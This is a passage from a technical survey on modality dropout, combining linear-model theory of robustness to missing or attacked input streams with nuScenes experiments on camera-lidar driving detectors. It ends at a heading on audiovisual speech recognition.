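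### What dropping streams does to a linear model

The effect of modality dropout on attacks is easiest to see in a linear model. The derivation below is an illustration, not a published result, although a published analysis of ordinary dropout contains the same penalty.

Let stream *i* contribute *s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ to the output, and let the model add up the contributions. Training uses squared loss, drops each stream independently at rate *r*, and multiplies the surviving streams by 1/(1 − *r*). Each contribution therefore has a random factor ξᵢ in front of it, which is 0 with probability *r* and 1/(1 − *r*) otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance *r*/(1 − *r*). Because the factors are independent, the expected loss over all masks is

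$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_i \xi_i s_i\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \textstyle\sum_i s_i\big)^2 + \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty on each stream's squared contribution, multiplied by one third when the dropout rate *r* is 0.25. The rescaling only simplifies the algebra. Without it, the same formula holds for weights multiplied by 1 − *r*.

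The penalty is averaged over the training data, so it limits how much a stream typically contributes, but an attacker can send atypical inputs. If the attacker can change stream *i* by at most ε in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), the most harmful change points along the stream's weights and shifts the output by ε‖*w*ᵢ‖.

These two quantities can be very different. Suppose a stream has two uncorrelated features with mean zero. The first has variance 1 and weight 0.5, and the second has variance 0.0001 and weight 10.

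| Quantity | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared contribution, which dropout penalizes | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Squared length of the weights | 0.25 | 100.25 |
| Worst shift in the output at ε = 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The second feature barely affects the dropout penalty, but it makes the worst attack about 20 times as harmful. It normally varies by only about 0.01, so even with a weight of 10 it contributes little. The attacker moves it by 0.1, ten times its usual variation, and shifts the output by 1, about twice the stream's whole typical contribution. A filter might easily spot a change of ten standard deviations, but that is a separate defense. If the feature improves predictions at all, modality dropout does almost nothing to stop the model from using it, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights would strongly discourage it.

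The published analysis is by Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, who studied dropout of individual features. With unlimited data, the weights that dropout produces in linear regression are

$$\beta^* = \Big(\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] + \tfrac{r}{1-r}\,\mathrm{diag}\,\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]\Big)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[YX]$$

Ridge regression, the standard method that penalizes squared weights, has a similar formula with the identity matrix in place of the diagonal matrix of average squares. Blanchet and colleagues point out that this difference makes dropout's predictions independent of the units used. Recording a feature in kilometers instead of meters multiplies its weight by a thousand and leaves the predictions unchanged. This property is usually good in statistics, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can change the recorded values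 by a fixed amount, because the same small change now has a thousand times the effect.

Dropout guarantees protection against one kind of adversary. Blanchet and colleagues describe a game in which an opponent multiplies each feature by a random factor. The opponent chooses the distribution of the factors, but they must be independent of each other and of the data, have mean 1, and lie between 0 and 1/(1 − *r*). Blanchet and colleagues proved that dropout noise is the most harmful choice for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The dropout training loss is therefore an upper limit on the expected loss under any such distortion of the training data. Their argument relies only on convexity, so it also works when one factor multiplies a whole stream.

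At a dropout rate of 0.25, theory predicts that the network will tolerate a camera signal that randomly fades or strengthens by up to a third. This prediction doesn't extend to PGD attacks, which add their own pattern, chosen for each image.

### Spreading weight over redundant streams

The same penalty can also reduce the harm from an attack. Suppose both streams carry the same quantity *z*, which has variance 1 and is the value to be predicted. Any weights that add up to 1 predict it perfectly. The sum of squared contributions averages 1 if all the weight is on stream 2, but 0.5 if each stream has half, so modality dropout favors the even split.

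At a dropout rate of 0.25, the best weights are 3/7 each, slightly below one half because the penalty also shrinks their total. An attack of size ε on stream 2 then shifts the output by 0.43ε, compared with ε in a model that relies on stream 2 alone. With more copies, the shift is smaller. An attack of size ε on stream 1 also shifts the output by 0.43ε, though it would have no effect on the model that relies on stream 2 alone.

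The shrinkage reduces accuracy somewhat on complete inputs, and more data does not remove this loss if the dropout rate stays fixed. In the example, doubling the rate from 0.15 to 0.30 more than quadruples the squared error on complete inputs, from 0.007 to 0.031.

*AffectVerse* (2026), an emotion recognition system, has a similar trade-off. Without modality dropout, losing a stream reduced performance by 5.12 percent. A dropout rate of 0.15 cut that gap by 63 percent, to about 1.9 percent, but reduced full-input performance by 0.57 percent. Doubling the dropout rate to 0.30 cut the gap to 0.66 percent but more than tripled the drop in full-input performance, to 1.95 percent. The linear model is too simple to predict these figures, but here too full-input performance fell faster than the dropout rate rose.

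### Protecting the worst single source

The full version of Kim and Ghosh's linear model also gives each source some information of its own. The answer is

$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3$$

Source 1 contains *z*₁ and *z*₃, and source 2 contains *z*₂ and *z*₃. To predict clean data perfectly, the model must give *z*₁ and *z*₂ the weights β₁ and β₂, but it can split β₃ into *g*₁ for source 1 and *g*₂ for source 2.

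Now add independent noise of variance σ² to every value in one source. The expected squared error is σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖*g*₁‖²) if the noise is in source 1, and σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖*g*₂‖²) if it is in source 2. Kim and Ghosh minimize whichever is larger, which they call the maximum single-source noise loss. The best split is

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\beta_2\|^2 - \|\beta_1\|^2}{\|\beta_3\|^2}\right)\beta_3, \qquad g_2 = \beta_3 - g_1$$

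(The paper's main text omits the final β₃, but the proof includes it.) The source whose own information matters less gets more of the shared weight, so that noise in either source does equal damage. If one source's own information is important enough (for instance, if ‖β₂‖² is at least ‖β₁‖² + ‖β₃‖²), the model should take all of the shared information from the other source.

For β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3, the errors in multiples of σ² are:

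| Split of the shared weight | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All from source 2 (0 and 3) | 1 | 13 |
| Even (1.5 and 1.5) | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Best (2 and 1) | 5 | 5 |

Kim and Ghosh show that training with noise in both sources at once leads to the even split. Modality dropout also leads to it if the three quantities are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the model must still fit clean data exactly, because the dropout penalty sums the squared contributions instead of taking only the larger one. In this example, the even split would reduce the worst error from 13 to 6.25, compared with an optimum of 5.

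For attacks, Kim and Ghosh analyze a linear classifier and let the attacker change every value in one source by up to ε. The largest shift this can cause in the output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights on that source. With the same numbers, the largest shift is 5ε if all the shared information comes from source 2, 3.5ε for the even split and 3ε for the best split, which is again 2 and 1.

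They conclude that if neither source dominates, training against attacks on both sources at once works as well as training against the worst single-source attack. This is true only if training happens to find the right split. Attacking both sources shifts the output by 6ε for every split between (0, 3) and (3, 0), so this training doesn't favor the balanced model over the lopsided one.

### Guarantees for deleted and corrupted features

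Theory about deliberately deleted inputs is older than modality dropout. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers against an adversary who knows the classifier and sets up to *K* features of each example to zero. If the correct answer is *y* = ±1, feature *j* contributes *y w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ towards it. The worst deletion removes the *K* largest contributions, which gives the loss

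$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[1 - y\sum_j w_j x_j (1-\alpha_j)\Big]_+, \qquad \alpha_j \in \{0,1\},\; \sum_j \alpha_j = K$$

The plus sign means negative values count as zero, so an example adds nothing to the loss once its score for the correct answer reaches 1. Finding the best weights is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly.

Globerson and Roweis simulated a task with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability. As the probability rose, a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, made more errors, while the robust classifier's error rate stayed about the same. The robust classifier also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits when they trained on only 50 images per digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. With 50 random deletions, it best distinguished 4 from 7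 when trained to withstand just 25 worst-case deletions, because a worst-case deletion does more damage than a random one.

Modality dropout deletes streams at random instead of choosing the deletion that most harms the network's performance. With two or three streams the difference is probably small, because each stream is often deleted on its own during training.

The 2006 method had no guarantee for new examples. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, supplied one. They limit the size of each weight to *C*, which encourages the classifier to use many features instead of relying on a few. In the simplest case, all *n* features are equally important, they lie between −1 and 1, and at least *P* of them always survive. Suppose every one of the *M* training examples keeps a score of at least κ for the correct answer after the worst deletion,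 and a proportionally higher score after smaller ones. Then, with 95 percent probability, the error rate on new examples under worst-case deletion is at most

$$\frac{2}{M-1}\left[\ln\frac{M}{0.05} + n\ln\frac{4PC}{\kappa}\right]$$

For 100 features, 10 of which the adversary may delete, with *C* = 1, κ = 1 and 100,000 training examples, the limit is 1.2 percent.

Dekel and colleagues extended this to corrupted features, but with a weaker adversary. The adversary chooses which *N* features to corrupt, and random values with mean zero then replace them. To keep the extra risk of error below *q*, the intact features need a score of at least

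$$C\sqrt{2N\ln(1/q)}$$

For *N* = 1,000, *C* = 1 and *q* = 0.01, this is about 96. An adversary who also chose the values could shift the score by 1,000, because the harmful changes would no longer cancel out.

Their conclusion that tolerance of corruption can match tolerance of deletion therefore applies only to random corruption. Suppose *n* equally weighted features each carry the correct answer as +1 or −1. The classifier is still correct after any deletion that leaves at least one feature. If an adversary can flip the values instead, it is correct only while fewer than half are flipped. Neither paper's guarantees cover a small PGD perturbation, which changes every value in a stream slightly.

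### The placeholder as a switch

A linear model treats the remaining streams in the same way whether or not another one is missing. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) shows this by writing out the score when a constant αⱼ replaces each missing value *x*ⱼ:

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} \beta_j\alpha_j + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \beta_j x_j$$

The placeholder changes only the constant part of the score. In the example with two identical streams, stream 1 keeps its weight of 3/7 when stream 2 is missing, although the best weight would then be 1.

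A nonlinear network can learn to switch to different weights when it recognizes the placeholder. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, almost any placeholder works. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) shows this for constant placeholders when one variable has missing values, and *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) shows it for nearly every rule for filling gaps in any number of variables.

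An attack doesn't provide that cue. A small network illustrates what can go wrong. Suppose again that both streams carry the answer *z*, now between 0 and 1, and that the placeholder is −1. ReLU is a common network unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - 1\big)$$

1. With both streams present, the second term is zero and the output is *x*₂.
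2. With stream 1 missing, the second term is still zero and the output is still *x*₂.
3. With stream 2 missing, the first term is zero, the inner ReLU equals 1, and the output is *x*₁.

The network gives the correct output in all three cases. If the training schedule never drops both streams at once and doesn't rescale the remaining stream, the network's modality dropout loss is zero, so training has no error left to reduce. But whenever both streams are present, the network relies entirely on stream 2. Changing stream 2 by ε therefore shifts the output by ε, twice as much as in a model that averages the streams. An attacker who can change a value by at most 0.03 can't move 0.5 close to −1, so the switch stays off.

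This is a serious problem for the argument that modality dropout protects against attack by spreading reliance across streams. Unlike a linear model, a network that can switch between streams can cope with a missing one without spreading its reliance. The example shows only that such a solution exists. Ordinary training might find a more balanced one, and the theory does not establish which is more likely.

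### Margins, sensitivity and the size of an attack

A result from Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on stream preference, applies to nonlinear networks and separates what matters for missing streams from what matters for attacks. In their model, each stream has its own encoder and a linear classifier combines the resulting features. For an example of class *y*, compare the score of the correct class with that of a rival class:

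$$h_y(x) - h_{\text{rival}}(x) = c_1\zeta_1(x_1) + c_2\zeta_2(x_2) + b$$

The margin ζᵢ is the distance from stream *i*'s features to the boundary between the two classes. It is positive if the features are on the correct side. The factor *c*ᵢ sets how much that margin counts in the final decision, and *b* is a constant difference between the two classes.

One more quantity, τᵢ, describes how sensitive a stream is. It is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the raw input. A perturbation δ of stream 1 can reduce the correct class's lead by at most *c*₁τ₁‖δ‖. To change the answer it must use up the whole lead, so its size must satisfy

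$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c_1\zeta_1(x_1) + c_2\zeta_2(x_2) + b}{c_1\tau_1}$$

Strictly, the guarantee for an example is the smallest such value over all rival classes. If the attacker can change both streams, the denominator becomes

$$\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2 + (c_2\tau_2)^2}$$

Suppose stream 1 has *c*₁ = 2, ζ₁ = 1.5 and τ₁ = 4, stream 2 has the value 1 for all three, and *b* = 0. The lead is 4. To succeed, an attack must have a size of at least 0.5 on stream 1 alone, 4 on stream 2 alone, or about 0.496 on both together. Attacking both is therefore hardly easier than attacking only stream 1, the preferred and sensitive stream. Yang and colleagues explain the damage from audio attacks in their experiments this way.

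When stream 1 is missing, the lead is instead

$$c_1\zeta_1(p) + c_2\zeta_2(x_2) + b$$

If the placeholder's margin is zero, this equals 1 in the example, and the answer is still correct. The sensitivity τ₁ doesn't appear, so raising it from 4 to 40 would not change the result of the missing-stream test, but it would shrink the guaranteed protection against an attack on stream 1 from 0.5 to 0.05.

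Modality dropout can improve some of these quantities. Training without stream 1 encourages a larger margin in stream 2, which increases the lead. It may also reduce *c*₁ if the network relied too much on stream 1. Both changes would make attacks on stream 1 harder, but no term in the dropout loss directly limits τ₁, and an increase in τ₁ can cancel the gains.

The bound only guarantees safety against attacks below a certain size. A small value doesn't prove that a small attack can succeed, and Yang and colleagues note that calculating the sensitivities takes a lot of computation. When streams interact before the final classifier, changing stream 1 can also alter the margin of stream 2, so a clean stream may no longer be a reliable backup. In their extension of the bound to this case, the denominator for an attack on stream 1 becomes *c*₁τ₁₁ + *c*₂τ₂₁, where τ₂₁ is the sensitivity of stream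 2's margin to stream 1's input.

Such interactions appear to matter when a stream is missing. Sui and colleagues found that losing the image generally hurt text-and-image models more if they used cross-attention, which lets one stream's features select information from the other, than if they combined their streams more loosely. They also measured the angle between the main directions that a fusion layer responds to and those in a model trained only on text. This angle correlated at 0.91 with the loss from removing the image, after they adjusted for differences between types of model.

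A second experiment makes it more plausible that the fusion layer is the cause, which correlation alone can't show. Sui and colleagues edited one layer of each trained model, turning those directions part of the way back towards the text-only model. This improved performance without the image and largely preserved it with both streams. In terms of the bound, the edit changes how the network responds to a placeholder, but its effect on sensitivity to small changes in a real image remains unknown.

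### Predictions that experiments can test

The theory doesn't settle whether modality dropout protects against attack, because the answer depends on how redundant the streams are and on what kind of solution the network learns. It does suggest several things to look for:

- Modality dropout should raise retention most where streams overlap. Complete inputs should suffer little at low dropout rates and increasingly at higher ones.
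- If modality dropout spreads reliance, attacks on the preferred stream should do less damage than before. Attacks on a stream that the network used to neglect may do more.
- Retention should be an unreliable guide to accuracy under attack. Two networks can score equally well with a stream missing and have very different sensitivities to small changes in it.
- If a network has learned a switch, its retention should fall when the tester uses an unfamiliar placeholder. Swapping in a real stream from a different example should do more harm than the familiar placeholder, because it looks normal and carries the wrong information.
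- Dropout should help more against random fading of a whole stream than against PGD, since only the fading resembles the noise in Blanchet and colleagues' guarantee.
- Adversarial training on single-stream attacks should protect against those attacks better than modality dropout does, because it penalizes sensitivity directly. It need not improve retention, since the placeholder lies outside the budget.

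## Experiments with lidar, camera or radar missing

Several groups have tested driving detectors with a whole sensor missing, mostly on the nuScenes recordings. A camera-lidar detector trained in the ordinary way usually detects almost nothing without lidar. Training with modality dropout restores most of a camera-only detector's performance and rarely worsens detection when all sensors work. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are mAP on the nuScenes validation set, out of 100.

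### The same detector with and without dropout

In *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), Yan, Liu and colleagues describe a detector, CMT, that turns camera images and lidar scans into lists of feature vectors and adds to each vector an encoding of its position in space. A transformer decoder then predicts a box for each of a set of candidate positions, using information from both lists. Because CMT joins the lists end to end, it can still run when one is missing.

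Yan and colleagues compared ordinary training, which always used both sensors, with "masked-modal training", their name for modality dropout. Masked-modal training used both sensors in half of the examples, only the cameras in a quarter and only lidar in a quarter. They also trained versions of the detector on one sensor alone, which show roughly what a good single-sensor detector can do, and retrained BEVFusion with masking.

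| Detector and training | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, ordinary | 69.1 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| CMT, masked-modal | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| CMT, trained on that sensor alone | – | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| BEVFusion, masked-modal | 68 | 63 | 32 |

After ordinary training, CMT detected nothing from the cameras alone. Masking raised its score to 38.3, about two points below the version that had only ever seen camera images. It also recovered most of the loss without cameras, and the score with both sensors went up by 1.2 points instead of down. Measured by NDS, the masked detector lost 4.8 points without cameras and 28.2 without lidar. (The text of the paper swaps these two figures, but its table has them the right way round.)

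The results for the retrained BEVFusion suggest that the benefit isn't limited to CMT. In *MetaBEV*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinarily trained BEVFusion with the lidar features set to zero, and it scored only 0.5.

Dropout can't help a detector whose design requires lidar. TransFusion, for example, finds candidate objects in the lidar data before it uses the images, so it has no output without lidar. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, objected to this dependence and gave the cameras a separate path. (Yan and Ge used a different detector of the same name, which also has a separate camera path.) But a separate path is not enough. When Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, ran both BEVFusion detectors without lidar, the detectors scored 0.0 and 0.2. To make their detector more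 robust, Liang and colleagues had also trained it on simulated lidar malfunctions. It then beat earlier detectors by 15.7 to 28.9 points under such malfunctions.

The MetaBEV experiments most cleanly separate the effect of training from that of architecture. MetaBEV builds a bird's-eye map using attention layers with separate parts for each sensor, so it can leave out a missing sensor instead of replacing its input with zeros. Ge and colleagues trained the same network twice, once with both sensors throughout and once with cameras alone, lidar alone or both, each a third of the time. They tested it on object detection and on map segmentation, which is marking areas such as lanes, crossings and car parks. They scored the maps by mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

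| Task and sensors at test time | Ordinary training | With modality dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, both sensors | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Detection, no cameras | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Detection, no lidar | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| Maps, both sensors | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Maps, no cameras | 27.0 | 53.7 |
| Maps, no lidar | 36.5 | 54.4 |

When lidar was missing, nearly all of the improvement in detection came from training with modality dropout. MetaBEV's flexible architecture scored 2.9 with ordinary training, compared with 0.5 for BEVFusion, and dropout added 36.1 points. When cameras were missing, the architecture also improved mapping. BEVFusion scored 4.1, while MetaBEV scored 27.0 with ordinary training and 53.7 with dropout.

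With both sensors working, dropout lowered the map score by 1.9 points. This drop is easy to miss because the paper's main comparison lists scores from differently trained networks side by side. The score of 70.4 with both sensors comes from ordinary training, while the two missing-sensor scores come from dropout training.

### Which sensor to drop, and how to combine the rest

Wang, Caesar and colleagues (*UniBEV*, 2023) used modality dropout in every fusion detector they trained, so their comparisons show what else matters when dropout is already in use. Half of their training steps used both sensors, a quarter used only lidar and a quarter used only cameras. To drop a sensor, they blanked its bird's-eye-view features rather than its raw data.

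UniBEV processes camera and lidar features with the same kind of attention layers, which should make the two resulting maps line up better. The table compares it with BEVFusion and with the group's reconstruction of MetaBEV, whose code wasn't public at the time.

| Detector, all with modality dropout | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
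| MetaBEV, reconstructed | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

With the same dropout schedule, the three designs' camera-only scores still differed by more than 12 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the other two designs' camera branches, which first estimate a depth for each pixel and so produce maps that align poorly with the lidar map. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since BEVFusion had a different image network and detection head. The reconstructed MetaBEV also scored well below the 39.0 reported in the original paper, partly because the group trained every model without data augmentation. UniBEV came close to its own single-sensor versions, which scored 57.8 on lidar and 36.9 on cameras.

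The group also compared ways of combining the two maps. Concatenation stacks their channels, so half of the channels are zero when a sensor is missing. Averaging avoids this. UniBEV's default is a weighted average, with a learned weight *a* between 0 and 1 for each channel:

$$F = a \odot F_{\text{camera}} + (1 - a) \odot F_{\text{lidar}}$$

If one sensor is missing, the other gets a weight of 1 in every channel. Concatenation scored a mean of 51.9 across the three sensor conditions, compared with 52.3 for plain averaging and 52.5 for weighted averaging. Avoiding the zeros helped only slightly, which suggests that a network trained with zeros in half of its channels works fairly well with them.

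Which sensor the network trained without mattered far more. Wang and colleagues still dropped one sensor in half of the training steps, but varied how often it was the lidar.

| Share of all training steps with cameras only / lidar only | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 0% | 63.2 | 45.5 | 36.0 |
| 37.5% / 12.5% | 64.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| 25% / 25% | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
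| 12.5% / 37.5% | 63.8 | 58.3 | 33.2 |
| 0% / 50% | 60.8 | 55.9 | 3.0 |

A network that often lost its cameras in training, but never its lidar, scored only 3.0 on cameras alone. Training without one sensor does not prepare a network to lose the other. But using cameras alone in just one training step out of eight was enough to bring the score to 33.2. Every run used some dropout, so the table can't show how the balanced schedule affects the score when both sensors work.

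### Why losing lidar usually hurts more

Much of the loss is unavoidable because cameras measure distance poorly. With masking, CMT lost 32.0 points without lidar, but the version trained only on cameras also scored 29.7 points below the full detector, so most of that loss comes from the sensors rather than the training. The nuScenes scoring also gives no credit for a car that is recognized but placed five meters too far away, since even its loosest threshold is four meters.

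That doesn't explain scores of zero, which a camera-only detector easily beats. Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, attribute them to over-reliance on lidar, with detectors taking their geometry from the lidar and using the images only to add detail. When both sensors are always present in training, the lidar already supplies distance, so the training loss does little to make a network learn it from images. This is stream preference, and the last row of the UniBEV table shows an extreme case. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found the same dependence when they simulated disturbances modeled on real cases, with most fusion methods failing when the lidar input was disrupted.

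Cameras matter more than lidar for map segmentation. BEVFusion scored 36.7 without lidar but 4.1 without cameras. Road markings are flat and painted, so images show them much better than distance measurements do. When trained on a single sensor, BEVFusion scored 56.6 with cameras and 48.6 with lidar. In both tasks, removing the sensor that was more informative on its own lowered the score more.

### Radar, lidar brightness and motion prediction

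*Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (Mohta, Chou and colleagues, 2020) studied a system at Uber that detects road users and predicts where they will go. The system combined lidar, radar and a front camera, and the data were more than 3 million frames that Uber recorded in dense city traffic. The design uses the positions of the lidar points to line up the other sensors, so the team couldn't remove lidar entirely. They removed only its intensity readings, which record how strongly each surface reflects the laser.

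During training, they dropped each input independently, at a rate of 0.2 for the camera and radar and 0.1 for lidar intensity. They replaced the final camera or radar features with zeros, and intensity with its training average. They used the same placeholders in the tests. For comparison, they also trained models that never received the input in question.

| Input removed and measure | Ordinary training | With modality dropout | Trained without that input |
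|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: vehicle AP | 81.2 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| Radar: vehicle position error (cm) | 41.3 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Camera: cyclist AP | 68.9 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Lidar intensity: cyclist AP | 63.7 | 72.2 | 71.6 |

The position error measures predictions three seconds ahead, and lower is better. In each case, modality dropout closed most or all of the gap to a model built without the missing input. Performance fell much less than in the lidar experiments because the system always kept its lidar points, and the other inputs mainly refined the information from those points.

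Dropout raised AP only from 74.6 to 74.8 for cyclists within the front camera's view, so the 2.3-point improvement over all cyclists must have come largely from those outside it. Blank camera features had apparently disturbed the ordinary model's detections of these cyclists, and dropout taught the network to ignore them.

With all sensors working, vehicle AP was 85.8 with ordinary training and 85.9 with dropout, while the position error rose from 36.0 to 36.8 cm. Higher camera dropout rates lowered AP with all sensors and raised it without the camera, so the team chose 0.2 as a compromise. Blanking camera features worked better than blanking the raw image, whether or not the camera was available.

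Hwang and colleagues designed CramNet to combine camera and radar data, and trained it with sensor dropout so that it could run on one sensor if the other failed.

### Training every combination, or adding a switch

Cha and colleagues prepare a detector for a missing sensor by training it on every sensor combination instead of dropping sensors at random. They start from CMT's design and, at every training step, compute a separate loss for cameras alone, lidar alone and both together. Their detector, MEFormer, scored 71.5 with both sensors and about 42 without lidar. CMT, trained with random masking and the same types of image and lidar encoder, scored 38.3 without lidar. The comparison favors training on every combination, although MEFormer also has an extra module that merges the predictions from each combination.

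Park and colleagues built MoME, which has one decoder for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. They trained all three together, then froze them and trained a small router to choose a decoder for each candidate object. They used modality dropout only when training the router, removing lidar a third of the time, the cameras a third of the time and neither otherwise.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
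|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, masked-modal | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.5 |

Without lidar, the router sent 92 percent of candidates to the camera decoder, and without cameras it sent all of them to the lidar decoder. This is a real example of the switch described in the theory section. The joint decoder handles nearly all candidates when both sensors work, so MoME's high retention is not evidence that this decoder relies evenly on both.

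### Newer detectors and brief outages

Detectors have since become considerably more accurate. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.9 mAP and 77.9 NDS with both sensors. Its detector processes sequences of eight frames, weights the sensors at each location by their estimated reliability, and uses a modality dropout rate of 0.15 in its fusion layers.

| Sensor removed from MambaFusion | NDS retained | mAP retained | Implied mAP |
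|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 87.9% | 85.2% | 63.8 |
| Lidar | 79.7% | 67.3% | 50.4 |

By the same calculation, CMT with masking retained 88 percent of its mAP without cameras and 54 percent without lidar. MambaFusion does much better without lidar, despite a far lower dropout rate. Dropout may not be the reason, though. Narayanan and colleagues ran ablations on the encoder, sensor alignment, the refinement stage and several loss terms, but they didn't train a version without dropout. Using several frames probably helps as well, since an object's apparent movement between images gives clues to its distance.

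*DifFUSER* (2024) gradually raises the dropout rate from 0 to 25 percent while training a diffusion model (a network that learns to turn noise into data) to rebuild the missing features.

All of these methods assume that at least one sensor still works. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, let each sensor drop out independently from frame to frame, so that sometimes the vehicle has neither. Their module attaches to a finished detector, whose own weights stay frozen, and works as follows:

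1. It stores the features of each sensor from the last six frames.
2. If a sensor drops out, a transformer predicts how its features have changed since the previous frame and adds that change to the stored ones.
3. A further transformer uses each sensor's features to correct the other's, giving less weight to predictions that it estimates to be unreliable.

The table shows scores when each sensor is missing half the time, which leaves a quarter of the frames with no sensor data.

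| Detector | Nothing missing | Half missing | Half missing, with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

ModalPatch leaves the features alone when nothing is missing, so it doesn't reduce accuracy in normal use, and it slowed the detectors only from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second on average. Most of the improvement came from its memory of earlier frames. For CMT, predicting features from those frames raised the score from 27.2 to 40.5, and exchanging information between sensors added the rest. The method suits short interruptions, because after a long outage the memory holds only the module's own predictions, and errors can build up.

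Some of the improvement may come from fixing a mismatch in how the tests removed the sensors. Li and colleagues measured 0.26 mAP for CMT with cameras alone, while Yan and colleagues reported 38.3, a score Park and colleagues also obtained with the public code. UniBEV has a built-in way to handle a missing input, and its camera-only score of 35.0 matches the original paper. The other detectors received arrays of zeros, which CMT may not have been trained on. Different trained weights could also explain the gap, but in either case a detector's tolerance of a missing sensor can disappear when a different group tests it.

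### Sensors that fail partly or without warning

Removing a sensor in software doesn't reproduce all the ways a real sensor can fail. In software, all of the sensor's data disappears at once and a known placeholder replaces it. Some detectors also receive a signal identifying the missing sensor. UniBEV, for example, needs this signal to shift its weights to the remaining sensor. A real sensor may instead lose part of its view, slip out of alignment or keep sending bad data that looks normal.

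Losing a single camera does little harm. It lowered CMT's NDS by 0.7 points on average, and by 1.1 points at most, when the front camera was missing. Losing part of the lidar can be nearly as bad as losing all of it. When Park and colleagues restricted the lidar to a 120-degree view, UniBEV scored 35.9, barely above its 35.0 with no lidar. With the same restriction, CMT scored 43.9 and MoME 50.6. MoME's router uses the features around each candidate object, so it can rely on lidar where data remains and on cameras elsewhere.

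The results depend heavily on the details of the simulation. With the lidar thinned from 32 beams to 4, Park and colleagues measured 54.9 for CMT and 55.0 for MoME. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, kept every eighth beam, which should also leave four, and measured 32.6 and 23.1. By their figures, both detectors would do better with no lidar than with a few beams, while Park and colleagues' figures suggest the opposite.

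A comparison within Dong and colleagues' tests is more informative about tolerance of bad data. They blanked all six cameras, left them on but made the images very dark and grainy, or shifted the lidar by 2 degrees and 20 centimeters relative to the cameras.

| Detector | Undisturbed | Cameras blank | Cameras very dark | Sensors misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 62.6 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
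| UniBEV | 65.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 52.6 |

All four detectors did worse with dark images than with no images, even though the dark images still contained some information. MoME scored best with blank cameras and by far the worst with dark images. Its router had learned to recognize when a sensor was missing, but not when its data was poor. Park and colleagues found that it sent 99 percent of candidates to the joint decoder on real night scenes. Good retention did not predict how well a detector would cope with these disturbances, even though nobody had chosen them to fool it.

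Training on the expected kind of damage can help, though not reliably. Ge and colleagues found that training MetaBEV on corrupted data raised its NDS from 47.0 to 54.3 with a 120-degree lidar view, but lowered it from 57.7 to 54.6 with fewer lidar beams. Dong and colleagues froze trained detectors and added a small correction module trained on damaged inputs, which raised BEVFusion's score with dark images from 58.8 to 63.2. On 200 frames from their own test vehicle, which had one camera and one lidar, the score rose from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night, but both sensors were working throughout.

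## Experiments with video missing from speech recognition

In the driving experiments, removing the more informative sensor did the most damage. Audiovisual speech recognizers usually lose the less informative stream, the video, because a speaker walks off screen or turns off the camera while the microphone keeps running. Blanking the video during training helps a recognizer cope with this loss, but it can also teach the recognizer to neglect lip movements, so that it makes more mistakes in noisy audio even when the video is available.

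### Why lip video helps, and why losing it can hurt

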